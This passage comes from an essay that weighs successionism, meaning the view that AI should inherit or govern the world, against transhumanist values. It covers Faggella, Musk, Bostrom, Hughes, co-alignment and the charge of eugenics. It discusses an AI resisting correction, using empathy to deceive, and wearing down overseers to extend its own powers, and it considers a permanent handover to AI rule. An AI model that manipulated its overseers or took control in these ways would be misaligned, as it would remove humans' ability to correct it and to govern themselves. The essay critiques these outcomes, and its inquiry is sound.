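Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, puts more weight on consciousness. He calls the capacity for experience and moral value a flame, and humanity the torch that now carries it. He asks why we shouldn't let a "worthy successor" carry the flame if the successor could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss and value that nobody can imagine.

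Elon Musk's post of 5 October 2026 is the most widely read recent statement on artificial successors, and also the hardest to interpret. He wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was describing a successor species. The writer Ruxandra Teslo concludes more cautiously in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that Musk seems to have made peace with the possibility.

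Musk's bootloader comparison leaves room for humans to survive. A real bootloader stays on the disk after the computer starts, and people might stay on Earth while machines spread through the galaxy. But a bootloader hands over control, and anyone who measures humanity's success by what machines do later gives little weight to what happens to people. Still, one short post is weak evidence of Musk's considered view. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over, and Musk later founded Neuralink to help people keep up with AI.

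### Killing people, or waiting for them to go

In a 2005 thought experiment, Bostrom imagines someone painlessly killing everybody and replacing them with six billion similar people. The world would contain about as much happiness, knowledge and love as before, so if only the totals mattered, the replacement would make no difference. Bostrom thinks people should strongly resist it, because six billion people would die against their will.

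He uses this to decide who should become posthuman. He writes that as many living people as possible should have the chance to explore the posthuman realm, and that it is not enough for someone to do so. Adding new posthumans to the population is no substitute, and replacing people with them is even less of one. A synthetic mind might explore more of that realm than any human could, but that would not give the chance to the people who had died to make room for it.

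A successionist could object that Bostrom's newcomers are no better off than the people they replace, while artificial minds might be enormously better off. If the newcomers were twice as happy, nearly everyone would still call the replacement mass murder. If they were a million times happier, some people might hesitate, and anyone who simply adds up happiness would have to approve. Transhumanists don't have to reason that way. Bostrom counts wide access as one of the conditions of the whole project, and killing the people who were supposed to have access would violate that condition.

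The futures that some people at the New York gathering wanted would fail this test even without mass killing. A biologist told Vox's reporter over drinks that AI should take charge of merging with humans, and that only a select group of people would make it through. Everyone else would face roughly the future Bostrom warned against.

It is harder to say what is wrong with human extinction if nobody dies early. If people found artificial companions so satisfying that each generation was half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would die out after about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Such a decline is plausible, since South Korea's fertility rate has for years been slightly below the level that would halve each generation. Everyone might still live comfortably and die in old age, leaving the world to machines.

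Bostrom's reason seems not to apply, because nobody kills anyone. But his essay also counts most deaths from ageing as involuntary and treats preventing them as urgent. If the machines could have kept people young and didn't, billions would still have died without the chance he wants them to have. If the machines did offer longer lives, many people would probably accept, and humanity would fade out much later, if at all. Fading out passes his test only if people turn down a real offer of a posthuman life and no company has designed its companions to put them off having children.

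In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, though nobody's life is any shorter. He thinks many people would lose heart in what they do, because much of its point depends on others who will live later. Artificial successors might make up for only part of this loss, and they would comfort some people more than others. A mathematician might be happy for machines to finish her proofs, but a cancer researcher would find it less consoling for machines to continue her work, because there would be no human patients left to benefit.

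I would not call this loss a wrong done to anyone if everybody had freely chosen it. It is more like the death of a language, which people can have good reason to regret and prevent.

### Agar's argument and Hughes's reversal of it

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the bioethicist Nicholas Agar appealed to a similar attachment to humanity in criticising four transhumanists, including Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes says that Agar described a real danger but blamed the wrong beings for it.

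According to Hughes, Agar bases his case on species-relativism, the view that people's values depend on the kind of creature they are. People therefore have no reason to want experiences that would turn them into something else. Agar also expected radically enhanced beings to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Even kind ones would threaten people's autonomy, because other people could not understand their abilities and would live under their power. Humanity has no obligation to create beings that would replace or govern it.

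Hughes thinks this argument fails against human enhancement because enhancement is gradual. Glasses, vaccines and cochlear implants all changed what bodies can do, and none of them produced a new species with its own interests. A woman who gets a neural implant for dementia and later a gene therapy against ageing still votes, pays taxes, grieves and loves her family. People will become enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund. Superintelligent machines, he argues, are arriving all at once, serve the profits of a few companies, and are opaque even to the people who build them.

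Hughes wants a strict "immigration policy" for machine minds, under which democratic states would decide whether to admit them, watch how they behaved, and extend their legal rights as they earned trust. He does not rule out machine citizens, because he has argued for decades that a being's rights should depend on its sentience and not its species. But he doesn't think that giving machines rights means letting them subjugate people.

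Hughes's argument depends less on gradualness than he suggests. A long series of small enhancements could eventually produce the beings Agar feared. AI has also developed one model at a time, and it has learned from human writing. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton told an audience in 2025 not to think of AI as "a new and alien thing", because it continues philosophers' long effort to understand human intelligence. Hughes himself calls billionaires the hostile posthumans of today, yet most of them became rich gradually, while still voting, grieving and loving their families.

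The democratic part of his case is stronger. If a health service offers an implant to everyone, no small group gets far ahead, and people can watch for harm before taking the next step. If only the rich could buy enhancement, Agar's objection would regain much of its force. It would also weaken against machines that a public body built slowly and could switch off.

### What a successor would have to inherit

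People who favour letting machine minds share the world with humans, or inherit all of it, might argue that these minds deserve to carry on human values because they descended from us, are conscious, or resemble us.

Descent is the weakest of these reasons. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) describes transhumanism as the view that humans will become posthumans much as apes became humans, with one kind of being passing through different stages. But no individual ape became human; apes had descendants who differed slightly from them. A successionist can say that AI is only a stranger kind of descendant. If so, the comparison shows that descent guarantees little, since the success of their human relatives has been bad for chimpanzees and gorillas.

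A researcher at a large AI company told a Vox reporter that he would accept human extinction because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI systems that had learned from human text. A fireproof library would also preserve that text, but few people would think this made extinction acceptable. A model trained on the text can do more with it than a library can, but whether the model acts on human values depends on what else its developers do.

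Consciousness matters much more, because Faggella's argument fails without it. If the machines feel nothing, the flame goes out when the last person dies, even if the machines keep working. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a world "a Disneyland without children". The astronomer Martin Rees openly accepts the condition that the machines must be conscious, and Faggella's interview with him is titled *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

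Even so, consciousness would not be enough. A conscious machine could be miserable or cruel, and under Rees's condition we should still step aside for it. There is also no reliable way to check whether a machine is conscious, since a model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence either way. This uncertainty is a strong reason to wait, because humanity can still hand over later if the evidence improves, but nobody can reverse extinction.

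An essay in the online magazine Berfrois argues that a future has moral worth only if people can recognise it as human, because human ethics stops making sense for beings that are too different. For example, murder means little to a digital mind with endless copies of itself. The essay suggests checking whether Shakespeare would still move those who live in that future. But many people alive today are unmoved by him, and a language model can discuss *Hamlet* fluently whether or not it cares about anything in the play. Requiring a future to be recognisably human would also exclude many of the posthumans Bostrom hopes for, whose best experiences may mean nothing to us.

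Lewis's theory gives transhumanists a better way to define how a successor should resemble people. The successor would have to care about things that people would want to want if they understood them fully and thought clearly, but it would not have to enjoy what people enjoy now. A machine that cared only about making copies of itself would probably fail this test, but one that loved a kind of music no human can hear might pass.

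This standard makes peaceful coexistence more likely than replacement. Most people would still believe, on reflection, that nobody should kill them to make room for someone better. A mind that had inherited human values would share that belief, so a successor willing to push people aside would not have inherited them. Moral progress does sometimes overturn what nearly everyone believes, as it did with slavery, and Faggella could cite this in reply. But abolition extended protection to people who had lacked it, whereas successionism would take it away from everybody.

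Vox answers that value is always value *to* someone, and human beings are valuable to themselves. On this view, a machine's joys would also have value, because they would be valuable to the machine. But people would no longer be under pressure to judge their own survival from the standpoint of the universe, which has no preferences about it.

### Revising values together

If machines could come to hold values worth having, people might learn from them instead of obeying or controlling them. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, propose that humans and AI shape their values together. They think imposing human values on a superintelligence won't work, because it might resist correction and would have no clear motive to keep learning from humans. They also expect human values to need to change as society does.

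In the external part of Zeng and colleagues' plan, automated tools would look inside the AI to find, explain and correct differences between its values and people's, but humans would make the final decision. In the internal part, developers would give the AI a sense of self, the ability to reflect on its own conduct, and empathy. They base this on mammals, whose care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They hope that an AI with similar feelings would look after people without needing a rule for every case.

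They want both parts because they recognise that understanding others can make an AI better at deceiving them. Empathy can also be selective. Mammals that are tender with their own young can be savage towards strangers, so an AI would need fairness too.

The harder problem is that humans' final approval doesn't show why they agreed. A hospital's AI might propose sharing patients' records without their consent, because this would save lives. The doctors refuse, but after two years of working with the AI, they agree. They may have learned that they were too strict about privacy, or the AI may have worn them down. The hospital could put the same arguments to patients and doctors who had never used the system, and let critics answer. It could also forbid the AI to argue for any change that would increase its own powers. Without safeguards like these, joint revision might turn into succession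 too slowly for anyone to notice.

Transhumanists still have reason to like the proposal. Bostrom says people should be ready to reconsider old habits and beliefs, and it would be odd to seek posthuman wisdom while refusing to learn from a mind that had some. The proposal also differs from CEV, in which the AI works out what people would want and its own wishes don't count.

### Kind rulers

Teslo is mainly concerned about people who want humanity to survive but would let AI run it. She moved to San Francisco in autumn 2026 and found that many people there regarded this "handover" as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who works at a large AI company, told her he didn't prefer it but could see no other option once superintelligence exists.

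Teslo gives the writer Scott Alexander as an example. In one version of handover he discusses, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She objects that even if the AI were kind, people would be living comfortably in a civilisation they no longer directed. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement.

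An old example from political philosophy supports her. A slave with a gentle master may do as he likes all day, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) builds a theory of freedom on this idea, and Agar makes much the same point about benevolent posthumans. A defender of handover could answer that a fully aligned AI would never change its mind. But people would have to be certain of that in advance, because they would have no remedy if they were wrong.

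Sutton instead answers that most people already have little say over who governs their country or controls nuclear weapons. He is right, and someone living under a dictator might gladly accept a kind AI in his place. But dictators die, and people have sometimes overthrown them, whereas an AI might stay in power indefinitely.

The best reply is that people could choose a handover by voting for it. Patients give up control to surgeons, and governments let central banks set interest rates, without anyone losing their freedom. But the patient wakes up, and parliament can change the law. A handover would be comparable if people could reverse it every few years and still knew enough to govern themselves when they did. A permanent handover is closer to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought no one should be free to do, and it would bind children who had no vote.

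This objection draws on transhumanists' own values. More put self-direction among his seven principles, and the *Declaration* defends people's choices about their own lives. Alexander, quoted by Torres, warns that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood". Living forever under the care of a wiser being seems rather like childhood too. However, the objection doesn't apply to every aligned superintelligence. One that prevented catastrophes, cured diseases on request and left the rest to people would take far fewer decisions away from them.

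### The charge of eugenics

Torres thinks the problem began long before anyone discussed a handover to artificial successors. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI inherited its aims from eugenics through transhumanism and related movements. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

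According to Gebru and Torres, eugenicists in the early 20th century tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Later eugenicists hoped to do so by altering individuals with genetic engineering and other technology. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this later wave and see AGI as its latest project, a superior being meant to bring about utopia. They argue that the promise of utopia lets companies excuse present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They would prefer engineers to build systems that have a definite purpose and that others can test.

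Some of the historical evidence is strong. Farman describes Huxley as a eugenicist who hoped to combine social equality with eugenic reform, and Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after his essay on transhumanism. In 1996, Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, in a message that included a racial slur. He apologised for the message in 2023. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would probably make this irrelevant.

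Transhumanism also has links to the AGI companies. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, later co-founded DeepMind. He and Demis Hassabis approached their early investor Peter Thiel around the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

One reply is that this is guilt by association. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists who developed much of modern statistics, but that is no reason for hospitals to stop calculating correlations. An idea's origins matter only if the original fault is still in it. Gebru and Torres would say that it is, because AGI research still treats intelligence as a single quantity that makes some beings better than others. In 2023, for example, Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics, which also discussed differences in average IQ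 between racial groups. The definition itself mentions only abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and using it doesn't require any belief about race. But if a company did assume that more intelligent beings matter more, that assumption would be objectionable whatever its origins.

Transhumanists also reply that they want enhancement to be voluntary. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, mostly without meaningful consent, whereas the *Declaration* would let a doctor accept or refuse an implant. This difference matters morally, and Bostrom cites the history of eugenics as a reason to insist on voluntary enhancement. But private choices can still cause harm collectively. If most parents selected embryos for the same traits, people without those traits might receive less support and face more contempt.

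Successionists cannot defend their position as voluntary, because they propose an outcome for everyone and few of them suggest asking everyone first. Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings. That must be an exaggeration, but successionists have offered no evidence that a majority agrees with them. The biologist who expected a select few to survive the merge comes closer to the old eugenics than anything in the *Declaration* does.

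The remaining reply is that the people under the label disagree too much to share a single aim. Farman, who is critical of transhumanism, says that it "is not a uniform project", and lists free-market libertarians, Hughes's social democrats, anarchists and a proposed Black transhuman liberation theology. Hughes wants strict controls on the machines that Faggella would put in charge. Gebru and Torres can answer that movements can disagree and still share origins, as Protestantism and Catholicism do. That answer defends their history of the movements, but it does not justify a verdict on every one of them. Many engineers who work on AGI may also have joined for the pay or because the problem interested them, without ever reading a transhumanist.
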